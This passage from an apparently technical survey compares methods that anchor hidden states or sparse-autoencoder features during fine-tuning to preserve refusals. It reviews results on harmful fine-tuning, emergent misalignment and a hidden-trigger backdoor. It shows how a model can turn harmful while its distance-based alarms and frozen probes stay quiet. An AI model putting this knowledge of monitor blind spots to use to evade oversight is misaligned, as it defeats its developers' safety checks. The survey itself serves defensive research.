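The right strength also depends on how far training would otherwise move the model. When all parameters were trainable, raising the loss weight from 1 to 100 improved both MMLU and average accuracy on the 15 tasks. With LoRA, which changed only 0.042% of the parameters, the same increase in the threshold loss's weight raised MMLU from 65.3 to 65.9 but cut average accuracy on the 15 tasks from 75.1 to 63.9.

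### Holding only the directions that matter

A penalty on the whole hidden state also resists movement that the new task needs. Developers can narrow it by anchoring only the final hidden state on harmful requests, or only the features of a sparse autoencoder. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, instead protect a small set of directions linked to refusal. Let the columns of B be perpendicular directions of length one that span this refusal subspace. The matrix P = BBᵀ then keeps the part of any vector that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. The penalty on a change Δh is

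‖P Δh‖²

If the subspace is the first axis, the penalty is 0 for moving a hidden state from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.2, 3) and 1 for moving it instead to (0.2, 1.6).

RefusalGuard uses representation fine-tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns small edits to the hidden states at chosen layers and positions. It penalises the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace. Asif and Amiri varied the strength λ of this penalty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, alignment is the cosine between the hidden state of a harmful prompt and its projection onto the original refusal subspace. Subspace movement compares the original subspace with one extracted again after training, and 0 means no movement. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.

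| Model | Alignment | Subspace movement | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0 | 7% | – |
| λ = 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 17% | 77.6 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9 |

A moderate penalty prevented most of the damage but lowered task performance by about one point. The strongest penalty restored the original attack success rate but lowered task performance by about three points. Without the penalty, the damage was greatest in the middle of the network, with alignment falling to 0.63 at layer 16, compared with 0.71 at layer 8 and 0.69 at layer 24.

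This comparison is cleaner than the paper's headline result, which compares two models that differ in the fine-tuning method as well as the penalty. In that result, after training on ten harmful examples, the same model had an attack success rate of 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. RefusalGuard also scored lower on school mathematics, at 67% compared with 76%. When the training data were harmless mathematics problems, the attack success rate was 36% with LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard, and RefusalGuard lost less than two points in mathematics.

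In the mathematics experiment, RefusalGuard applied its penalty only to mathematics problems, yet it protected refusals of harmful requests. This may be because each edit adds a combination of a few learned directions. If these are all perpendicular to the refusal subspace, the penalty is zero on every input. When all of a model's weights are changing, a penalty of zero on some inputs does not guarantee a penalty of zero on others.

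RefusalGuard compares each hidden state just before and just after an edit, not with the reference checkpoint's hidden state, so it can miss changes that an ordinary anchor would penalize. For example, an edit at layer 8 can move the state in a permitted direction, and later layers can turn that into movement within the refusal subspace at layer 16. The penalty at layer 16 would not include this movement because it covers only the edit made there.

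An alignment of 0.91 means that the subspace holds about 0.91², or 83%, of the squared length of a typical harmful prompt's hidden state. The paper's analysis uses only four directions out of 4,096, so they probably capture much more than refusal, perhaps including properties common to all prompts.

### Comparing anchors on outputs, weights and attention

*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* compared anchors using attention sensitivity, a diagnostic for learning from examples in the prompt. It measures how much the last token's attention changes when the experimenters scramble the answers in those examples. The attention anchor penalised changes to the same attention patterns, in layers 8 to 16 of Llama-2-7B. The table gives the results after 5,000 steps of instruction tuning.

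| Anchor | Attention sensitivity | Accuracy on 240 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.516 | 37.1% |
| None | 0.500 | 37.5% |
| Outputs (KL) | 0.494 | 38.3% |
| Weights (L2) | 0.500 | 36.3% |
| Attention | 0.500 | 36.7% |

These results can't show which anchor is best. The model hardly changed on either measure without an anchor, so there was little change for an anchor to prevent. Accuracy with the attention anchor also ranged from 31.3% to 42.9% across three random seeds, a spread much larger than the differences between anchors.

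They also don't show an output anchor hiding a change in attention, because attention sensitivity stayed about the same in every case. The paper infers the risk of masking from what an output penalty leaves unconstrained. An attention anchor, in turn, doesn't constrain the content of the hidden states, because attention patterns determine which tokens the model draws on, not what information it copies from them. A frozen probe could therefore fail even if every attention pattern stayed the same.

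The paper argues for an attention anchor whose penalty measures the same thing as the diagnostic, which makes the diagnostic easier to interpret. But this also makes the diagnostic less independent as evidence. In another of the paper's experiments, training a model to maximise attention sensitivity raised it to 1.413, just below the maximum of √2. Correct examples still helped the model no more than scrambled ones on the main test, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 27.9%. Anchoring is less risky because it pulls the model towards a state known to work, but a small distance on the anchor inputs mainly shows that training minimised the penalty. A frozen probe on new inputs is a better test of whether the concept is still readable.

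## Does anchoring sparse-autoencoder features protect concepts better?

A squared-distance anchor on hidden states penalises changes by their size, regardless of direction, so it penalises a change that erases a concept no more than an equally large change that erases nothing. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a developer can instead penalise changes to some features and leave the rest free. RefusalGuard also penalises changes along certain directions, but only for a concept chosen in advance, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidate features.

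Some methods constrain whichever features are active on an input, while others constrain a short list of features linked to safety.

### Reweighting old features

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, designed SAE-FT for the image half of CLIP. They first trained an SAE on the vectors that the original model computes for the training images. The SAE has 2,048 features and keeps the 16 strongest for each image. They then froze it and fine-tuned the model, running every image through both the current model and the original.

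Let Δr be the change in an image's vector, Δs the change in its feature values, and W_d the SAE's decoder. SAE-FT adds this penalty to the loss:

λ₁ ‖Δr − W_d Δs‖² + (λ₂ / p) Σ |s_k|

Here p is the number of features, and the sum covers only features that were inactive on that image in the original model. This discourages the model from activating new features but lets it freely strengthen or weaken those that were already active. W_d s is the SAE's reconstruction of the vector, so Δr − W_d Δs is the change in reconstruction error. By penalising this change, the squared term anchors the part of the vector that the SAE can't describe.

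For example, suppose vectors have five numbers and four features, "ladder", "red paint", "wheels" and "snow", each depend on one of the first four numbers. No feature depends on the fifth, and the SAE keeps the two strongest features. The original vector for a picture of a fire truck is (1, 3, 0, 0, 0). The table compares the penalties for three changes, with λ₁ and λ₂ set to 1.

| New vector | What changed | Squared distance | SAE-FT, squared term | SAE-FT, new features |
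|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | "Ladder" strengthens and "red paint" weakens | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 1, 0, 0) | "Wheels" replaces "ladder" | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 3, 0, 0, 1) | The vector moves where no feature reads it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A squared-distance anchor penalises the reweighting four times as heavily as the replacement, while SAE-FT penalises only the replacement. But it would also let "ladder" fade from 1 to 0.01 without penalty. A monitor that raises an alarm when "ladder" exceeds 0.5 would then fail, even though the feature is still active.

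Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and also tested it on four shifted versions of it, including sketches and artistic renderings. They compared SAE-FT with a squared-distance anchor on the same image vectors and with weight averaging, which takes the mean of the original and fine-tuned weights. Unexplained variance is the share of variance in the new vectors that the original model's SAE does not reconstruct.

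| Training | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| No anchor | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weight averaging | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Squared distance | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

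Without an anchor, the old SAE's unexplained variance rose above 1, which means its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector for every image. Both anchors prevented this, and accuracy with the two anchors differed by no more than it varied between training runs.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the features survived. Weight averaging was about as accurate as SAE-FT on the shifted images, but its feature overlap was only 0.43.

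### Nearly the same geometry, different features

The squared-distance anchor kept CKA at 1.00 after rounding, and the old SAE reconstructed the new vectors almost as well as the original ones, but a substantial share of the active features changed. A rotation shared by all the vectors can't explain the lost overlap, because it would have made the reconstructions worse.

The anchored model replaced between a fifth and a third of its active features, depending on how overlap is defined. Morelli and colleagues divide the number of shared features by "the number of overall active features". If that means the 16 active features of one vector, an overlap of 0.67 means about 11 of them remained. If it means all features active in either vector, about 13 remained.

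Some of this turnover may be trivial, as in the experiment by Galichin and colleagues, because a tiny movement can replace the weakest active features. Morelli and colleagues don't report how strong the replaced features were.

Such a movement barely changes a linear probe's score, so a squared-distance anchor may be enough for someone who uses linear probes. But the same movement could mislead someone who monitors whether a particular feature is on or off.

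SAE-FT raised the overlap to 0.78. This gain is modest for a penalty that directly targets newly active features, and the overlap is close to a measure of the penalty itself. A more independent test used CLIP's original text vectors as frozen classifiers on four other image datasets. The original model scored 86.7% on average and the model without an anchor scored 83.1%. SAE-FT and the squared-distance anchor both scored 87.8%, so anchoring features had no advantage over anchoring the whole vector on the paper's most direct test of frozen readers.

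SAE-FT did have an advantage on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the original model performs badly and has more to learn. On the shifted test set, it scored 38.1 on a measure that weights all species equally, compared with 34.7 for the squared-distance anchor. SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 points between runs, however. On satellite images, the two methods tied at 42.8%. The freedom to reweight features may help when the task requires large changes to the model.

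In one of the paper's examples of this reweighting, the original model mistakes a pirate ship for a schooner, and its "schooner" feature is stronger than its "pirate ship" feature. After SAE-FT, both features are still active, but "pirate ship" is stronger. Across ImageNet, the active features also pointed more towards the correct class after SAE-FT, with a weighted average cosine of 0.086, compared with 0.058 in the original model and 0.071 under the squared-distance anchor.

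The results also depend on the SAE's settings. When Morelli and colleagues changed the size of the dictionary or the number of active features without retuning the penalty, average accuracy on the shifted versions of ImageNet fell to between 60.7% and 62.4%. The squared-distance anchor, which needs no SAE, did better than all of these variants.

### Feature snapshots in language models

Zhang and colleagues built SAE-FD for language models that learn a series of tasks with LoRA. Their SAE encodes the output of the last layer's feed-forward block. After each task, they run 200 of its examples through the model and store this output for every token, which takes about 0.8 gigabytes. At each training step on later tasks, they run the current model on a batch of the stored examples. The frozen SAE encodes the stored and current outputs, and the penalty compares the two sets of feature values.

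Each snapshot comes from the model after a particular task, so SAE-FD has several reference checkpoints. Nothing anchors the model during the first task, so a probe fitted to the original model would have no protection then, and the first snapshot would preserve whatever drift had already happened.

The penalty combines a cosine loss on the old and new feature vectors with a magnitude loss, which is the average squared change in the features that were active in the snapshot. Suppose the snapshot's feature values are (3, 1, 0, 0). If they double to (6, 2, 0, 0), the cosine loss is 0 and the magnitude loss is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. If a new feature becomes active instead, giving (3, 1, 2, 0), the magnitude loss is 0 but the cosine loss is about 0.15. So only the magnitude loss strictly leaves inactive features free for new tasks, although Zhang and colleagues say this of their method as a whole.

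Instead of fixing the penalty strength λ, they adjust it during training so that the penalty makes up a share ρ of the total loss. The target is

λ* = ρ / (1 − ρ) × L_task / L_features

With ρ = 0.15, a task loss of 1.7 and a feature loss of 0.1 give a target of 3. At each step, λ moves 5% of the way towards the target, which is limited to between 0.2 and 10. Since the task loss is high when a new task begins, the anchor usually starts strong and then weakens. On the second task, λ fell from 10 to 0.2. If drift doubles the feature loss, the target λ halves, so within those limits the penalty's share of the loss doesn't grow as the model drifts further.

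Zhang and colleagues tested SAE-FD on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that include classifying opinions, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
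| LoRA without protection | 34.30% | −18.50 |
| Learning without Forgetting (outputs) | 41.86% | −6.50 |
| EWC (weights) | 42.36% | −5.97 |
| GORP (restricted gradients) | 50.40% | −0.70 |
| SAE-FD | 52.70% | −0.46 |

Many of the figures for competing methods come from other papers with different training settings. GORP, for instance, made one pass through each task's data, while SAE-FD made three to seven. The small gap between these two methods is therefore weaker evidence than the large gap between SAE-FD and unprotected training.

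The adaptive λ seems to have mattered a lot. With λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 51.41% and backward transfer was −2.38. But Zhang and colleagues tried no other fixed value, and the adaptive λ often started far above 1, so a stronger fixed penalty might have produced some of the same gain.

To test whether the SAE itself helps, they replaced the feature penalty with the squared distance between the raw 4,096-number outputs.

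| Model | Penalty | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Raw squared distance | 51.31% | −0.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | SAE-FD | 53.50% | −0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | Raw squared distance | 56.80% | −3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | SAE-FD | 57.13% | −1.47 |

SAE features did better in both models, but SAE-FD also uses a cosine loss and a selective magnitude loss, which the alternative lacks. Applying the same two losses to the raw outputs would show how much of the gain comes from the SAE. The accuracy difference on Mistral is also smaller than the gap between this SAE-FD result and the 57.80% the paper reports for the same model elsewhere.

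It is also unclear whether the features correspond to concepts. Zhang and colleagues trained each SAE on the last token of up to 2,000 texts from each of eight datasets. This gave them at most 16,000 hidden vectors for 32,768 features, so some features could describe individual texts. The SAE also fit the model less well over time. On Vicuna, its unexplained variance rose from 5.35% before the first task to 9.71% after the eighth. The experiment is good evidence that feature penalties can limit forgetting, but Zhang and colleagues didn't track any labelled concept through training.

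### Constraining weights and features together

A more selective approach protects only features linked to safety. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine a penalty that protects these features with a constraint on the weights. They call the method "coupled weight and activation constraints" (CWAC) and argue that neither constraint is sufficient alone.

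Their argument starts from one layer with weights W, input h and output y = f(Wh). If both change slightly from their original values W₀ and h₀, the output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Holding the weights fixed removes ΔW h₀ but leaves W₀Δh. Holding the input fixed does the reverse. Either way, they argue, the output can still drift towards unsafe behaviour.

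This is correct for a single layer, but earlier layers produce the input h, so holding every weight in the network fixed would hold h fixed too. The argument therefore applies only to partial constraints, which cover only some layers, inputs or directions and in practice include every constraint that lets the model learn.

The argument is weaker as proof that safety requires both constraints, because it gives an upper limit on the drift, and a high limit allows a large change without implying one. Suppose f leaves its input unchanged, W rises from 2 to 3 and h falls from 3 to 2. Both change considerably, but the output is still 6.

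CWAC's weight constraint covers the final matrix of the feed-forward blocks in intermediate layers. Peng, Zhang and colleagues record the inputs X that this matrix receives when the original model refuses harmful prompts. They then find the directions in which these inputs are close to zero and build a projection Π that keeps only those directions. Replacing each update ΔW with ΔWΠ gives

(W + ΔWΠ)X ≈ WX

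so the matrix responds to those inputs almost exactly as before. For example, suppose that harmful prompts always produce inputs along (1, 0). The projection turns an update of (3, 4) into (0, 4), which has no effect on the input (1, 0). But if changes in earlier layers move that input to (1, 0.5), the update changes the output by 2. A penalty that keeps the activations near their old values can reduce this problem, which is the best reason for combining the two constraints.

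For the activation penalty, they trained an SAE on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refused. They picked 100 safety-related features and penalised squared changes in their values on harmful prompts, leaving the SAE's other features unpenalised.

They fine-tuned four chat models on harmless tasks, then measured what percentage of the models' responses to unseen harmful prompts a classifier flagged as unsafe. These averages over sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics are calculated from the paper's results for each task.

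| Model | No constraint | Weights only | Features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Each constraint by itself prevented at least half of the harm, and the weight constraint always did better than the feature penalty. Combining them gave the best average in three models. In Mistral, adding the feature penalty made the model less safe on all three tasks.

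Adding the feature penalty to the weight constraint raised average task accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points in every model, although an extra constraint would normally leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the safety and accuracy gains is due to chance. The protection weakened at high learning rates, where CWAC's harmful score rose from 35% to 68%.

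Peng, Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison with a penalty on 100 randomly chosen features, or with one on the whole hidden state for the same harmful prompts. Either comparison would test whether choosing safety features matters. Their results support protecting refusals with activation penalties, but give little reason to prefer SAE features.

### What a frozen dictionary leaves out

An SAE trained on the reference checkpoint has no feature for a concept that the model learns later. SAE-FT discourages the model from representing a new concept with its own direction, because its squared term penalises movement that the old features can't describe. The model may instead represent the concept as a mixture of old ones. If a new disease activated "lung" and "virus", both features would stay in use, but anyone reading their old labels would miss the disease. If an anchor covers only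 selected features, the new concept can have its own direction, but the old SAE still has no feature for it.

The dictionary also misses part of what the original model represents. In the CLIP experiment, the SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained even before fine-tuning. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* provides evidence that this unexplained part can hold meaningful information. It splits hidden states into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder, then trains detectors on each to tell whether the model saw a given document during fine-tuning. Across ten combinations of model and SAE, the detectors did better on the remainder. SAE-FT penalises changes to the remainder, but CWAC's feature penalty doesn't, so a concept represented there could change without increasing that penalty.

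Which concepts the dictionary contains depends partly on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 hidden states, changing only the random seed for the SAE's initial weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, but about 10% recurred in no more than 5%.

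This instability doesn't affect the anchor during fine-tuning, because the SAE is frozen. But it makes the list of protected features partly arbitrary, since a developer who trained the SAE again might protect a different set.

The unstable features were mostly less important than the stable ones. They tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still harmed the model's predictions less. But unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features, so a rare concept that matters for safety might be among them.

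Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely recurred individually but together spanned similar subspaces in every SAE. In an artificial dataset, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but disagreed about those 20. These results suggest anchoring the whole subspace, as RefusalGuard does for refusal, because such a penalty wouldn't depend on which directions each SAE learned within it.

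Developers can also choose a more stable type of SAE. In an older design that penalises large feature values instead of keeping the 64 strongest, only 0.3% of features were unstable. But it explained 83% of the variance in the hidden state, compared with 89% for the newer design. Extra training of the newer design reduced its share of unstable features only to about 8%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) added a small penalty on the SAE's weights, which raised the share of features common to three seeds from 1.9% to 22.5% on images of handwritten digits.

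### Do protected features keep their role?

A feature can keep its direction and still have a different effect on the model. Li (2026) showed this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on the same image model. Li removed one feature from the hidden states and measured how the model's output changed, then did the same with the feature's closest match in another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In one layer, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their directions matched well.

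Features with similar directions can respond to different parts of an image. At its own layer, a feature adds its value times its direction to the hidden state. Li shows that the relative squared difference between the contributions of two features is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their values across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The same formula can describe one feature before and after fine-tuning. A frozen SAE fixes its direction, so c = 1. If its strength stays the same (r = 1) but ρ falls to 0.8, the difference is 0.4, above Li's limit of 0.25. SAE-FT allows this kind of change, since it lets active features change their values freely. SAE-FD and CWAC penalise such changes on their anchor inputs.

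Even a small difference at the feature's own layer doesn't guarantee a similar effect on the output. One of Li's pairs had a difference of 0.18 at that layer but 0.45 at the output, even though the later layers were identical. Fine-tuning can change those later layers too. Testing whether a protected feature keeps its role would therefore require removing it from the model before and after anchored training and comparing the effects. The papers on SAE-FT, SAE-FD and CWAC report no such test.

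The closest work is *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which studied emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and looked for SAE features that had changed. They kept the features that could cause misbehaviour when added to the original model and reduce it when the misaligned model was steered in the opposite direction. These tests establish that the features have a causal role before the anchored training begins, which is stronger evidence than their activity on harmful prompts.

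They then started again from the original model and added a one-sided penalty. For a feature that promotes misalignment, with current value z and original value z₀, it is

max(0, z − z₀)²

The penalty applies only if the feature becomes stronger than in the original model. With features chosen from the financial experiment, a strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of narrow training. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, with a relative loss of about 4% in task performance. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points.

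However, the misalignment returned with longer training, despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with other features or layers taking over the same function. A feature that controls a behaviour in the original model may therefore stop being a reliable sign of that behaviour, even if an anchor keeps its value low.

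## Can representations stay close while the model's behaviour changes?

Other anchors besides BLOCK-EM can also hold their targets in place while the model's behaviour changes. A layer's computation depends on its weights as well as the hidden states it receives, so an anchor on hidden states leaves part of that computation free to change.

### New weights and drifted inputs

The argument for CWAC separated the effects of changed weights and changed inputs approximately. Wu separates them exactly for a linear layer with the response Y = KW, where each row of K is the hidden state that enters the layer for one input and W holds the layer's weights. With K₀, W₀ and Y₀ for the reference checkpoint,

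Y − Y₀ = K₀(W − W₀) + (K − K₀)W

The first term is the effect of the new weights on the old inputs, and the second is the effect of passing the drifted inputs through the new weights.

For example, suppose a hidden state has a "harmful" value of 4 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.5, which adds 2 to a score for refusing. Training lowers the weight to 0.1 and raises the harmful value to 5, so the layer now adds only 0.5. The change in the weight accounts for 4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −1.6 and the change in the harmful value for (5 − 4) × 0.1 = 0.1, a total of −1.5. A perfect anchor would keep the harmful value at 4, which would remove only the 0.1. A frozen probe would then give the same harmfulness reading as before training, but the layer would add 0.4 to the refusal score instead of 2.

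The same applies to a whole network. If an anchor held the output of layer 15 fixed, the second term would be zero at layer 16, but new weights in layer 16 could still produce a different response. All later layers would then receive drifted inputs. Braun and colleagues found in linear networks that the same hidden states can support different functions.

Freezing the later layers would remove the first term, but any drift the anchor allowed could still grow as it passed through them. This happened in one of Wu's runs, which trained only the 48-layer model's lookup table for short token sequences and froze all the other weights. The model reads this table at its second layer. On mathematics text, the hidden states had drifted by 4% at layer 12, 9% at layer 24 and 35% at layer 36. In the last layer's feed-forward block, the inputs had drifted by 22% and the outputs by 75%. A small distance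 at an anchored layer therefore doesn't guarantee a small distance at later layers.

### When drift changes the next word

Wu also froze the output layer in every run, so the rule given earlier for the gap between two tokens' scores applies. Let a = u_y − u_c be the difference between the output layer's vectors for tokens y and c, and let the margin m be the score of y minus the score of c. If the final hidden state h drifts by Δh, then

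m_new = m_old + a · Δh

This holds for drift of any size, because the output layer is linear.

Suppose the final hidden state has length 100, y leads c by a margin of 5, and a has length 2. The table compares two drifts, the second perpendicular to both a and h.

| Drift | Relative drift | Cosine with the old state | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 3, directly against a | 3% | 0.9995 | 5 − 2 × 3 = −1 |
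| Length 30, perpendicular to a | 30% | 0.96 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The smaller drift makes c overtake y, while a drift ten times as large doesn't change the margin between them. Any measure based only on the size of the drift, or on its angle to the old state, would wrongly rank the larger drift as having more effect on that margin.

Dividing the margin by the length of a gives the distance to the point where the two tokens tie, here 5/2 = 2.5. Any drift shorter than this leaves y ahead of c. To guarantee that y stays ahead of every other token, the drift must be shorter than the smallest such distance, which doesn't always belong to the token with the second-highest score. A third token that scores 6 below y but has a difference vector of length 4 is only 1.5 away. The drift of 30 in the table could therefore still change the answer by raising this third token's score above y's.

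Random drift would have almost no component along a, as in the earlier probe example, but fine-tuning drift isn't random. If the model strongly prefers y and the new training data have c as the target, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is approximately a = u_y − u_c. Gradient descent therefore moves the final state along −a, the direction in which the least drift changes the answer. An anchor that penalises drift equally in all directions does little to prevent this change because it requires so little drift.

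Wu's measurements also show that the size of drift is only loosely related to a model's behaviour. The original model's top choice for the first token matched the reference solution in 60 of 64 programming problems. That token remained the top choice in all 60 after each of the three training methods, although the hidden states had drifted by 15% to 39%. Only ten mathematics problems had a matching first token, but training the lookup table alone changed the top choice in four of them, with a drift of 26%. The original model's top token probably had a larger lead over other tokens on the programming problems.

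Large drift can also accompany better performance. The separate LoRA adapters caused 64% drift on mathematics text but raised the number of correct answers from 71 to 94 out of 128. The shared adapter, which caused 97% drift, lowered the number to 32. Much of both changes came from how often the model stated its final answer in a form the grading program could read.

### Harmful answers at a constant distance

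In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can become harmful while staying close to its reference checkpoint. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples with a penalty on distance from the original model, and used a classifier to count harmful answers to requests outside the training data.

| What the penalty covered | Training steps compared | Distance from the original model | Harmful answers |
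|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60 and 600 | 0.90, then 0.88 | 8%, then 73% |
| Hidden states at all layers | 120 and 480 | About 35 at both | 12%, then 59% |

For comparison, they also trained the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, without a penalty. This harmless training moved both the weights and the hidden states further than the harmful training did, so an alarm based on distance alone would have flagged the harmless model rather than the harmful one.

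Behaviour may change while distance does not because, in the margin formula, the margin also depends on the drift's direction. In the example above, a drift of length 3 perpendicular to a leaves the margin at 5. If the drift then turns to point against a, its length remains 3 but the margin falls to −1. Lu and colleagues also averaged the drift over layers, so a decrease in some layers could have offset an increase in others.

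These tests were severe because every training example rewarded a harmful answer, so gradient descent favoured any change that produced such answers with little extra penalty. Harmless fine-tuning data don't create that pressure. Lu and colleagues also report only one penalty strength for each test, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more refusals but reduced how much the model learned. Still, the tests show that a steady distance from the reference checkpoint doesn't prove that a model is still safe.

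### Anchoring the final hidden state

Lu and colleagues propose anchoring the final hidden state instead, since it alone determines the token scores when the output layer is frozen. They penalise its squared distance from the original model's state at the last token of a few harmful prompts.

Their main experiment used eight such prompts and four tasks: sentiment classification, news classification, school mathematics and general instruction following. In each task's training data, 10% of the examples were harmful, as if a customer had uploaded them to a fine-tuning service. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

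| Defence | What it constrains | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.70% | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | Sensitivity to drift in hidden states | 62.53% | 73.34 |
| Booster | Learning along harmful gradient directions | 62.33% | 73.66 |
| Lisa | Distance between weights | 52.45% | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | Probabilities of the first few output tokens | 25.10% | 76.04 |
| Final-state anchor | Final hidden state on harmful prompts | 5.68% | 78.17 |

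These defences differ in more than where they constrain the model, so the table doesn't show that the final hidden state is the best place for an anchor. Lu and colleagues ran a better test by moving their own penalty from layer to layer. With the penalty at layer 2, 76.8% of answers were harmful. The share fell gradually to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer.

They explain that the layers after the anchor can rebuild the harmful answer. In Wu's split, the new weights in those layers change the response even if the layers' inputs stay the same, and two layers were apparently enough to do this. The strength of the penalty may also have varied with depth. The norm of the hidden states usually grows towards the end of a network, so the same relative drift produces a larger squared penalty there.

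This layer test nearly shows whether a concept can stay readable at an anchored layer while the model stops acting on it. But Lu and colleagues didn't report how far the states at each anchored layer drifted or apply a probe there. So it is unknown whether a frozen probe at layer 30 would still have recognised the requests that the model went on to answer.

The method depends on the output layer staying frozen. If training could change that layer, the margin a · h could fall even if h stayed the same. In the earlier example, h has length 100, so changing a by 0.06, or 3% of its length, in the direction opposite to h lowers the margin by 6 and lets c overtake y.

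The anchor covers only the last token of each prompt, so even with a frozen output layer it directly protects only the first token of the answer. Every later token depends on hidden states at later positions, which the penalty doesn't include. The results suggest that a refusal usually continues once it has begun. Lu and colleagues note that their method doesn't directly defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals without changing its weights.

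The anchor limited harmful answers in a fairly wide range of harmful fine-tuning tests. Across three models and training sets with 5% to 30% harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 4.1% and 10.3%. The protection also lasted through 50 passes over the data. In another test, the training data taught the model to give harmful answers only when a request contained a hidden trigger. The anchored model gave harmful answers to 4.7% of requests with the trigger, compared with 65.7% without a defence. A single anchor prompt was enough to reduce harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%.

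All these tests used new requests from BeaverTails, the same collection as the harmful training examples. Lu and colleagues explain why a single anchor prompt works by showing that harmful requests lie close together in the final layer. The average squared distance from one anchor prompt was 2.5 for harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were sentences from film reviews, so part of that gap may reflect the difference between a question and a review. Further tests could use harmful requests from other collections to see how far the protection extends, and harmless questions that sound dangerous to see whether the anchor makes the model refuse too much.

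Like an output anchor, the final-state anchor leaves the earlier layers free to reorganise, so a frozen probe there could still stop working.

### Harmfulness stays readable as refusals weaken

In the 138 fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested, described earlier, behaviour changed but, by contrast, a frozen probe kept working. A lower refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguishes them but refuses less often.

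Cao and colleagues trained most of these models with LoRA and the rest with all weights trainable. Afterwards, 84 of them complied with a larger share of harmful requests, by at least ten percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the increases, while school mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama 3 chat model on only 100 harmless examples raised its rate of harmful answers to 75.4%, while other abilities that the researchers had trained into their models declined much less.

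Cao and colleagues applied each frozen probe at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, where the model computes the first token of its answer. They measured how much of the original separation d′ between harmful and harmless requests remained after fine-tuning, with 1 meaning no change. The table gives medians.

| Probe | Request: refusals weakened | Request: refusals kept | Before the answer: refusals weakened | Before the answer: refusals kept |
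|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refit | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of the request, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

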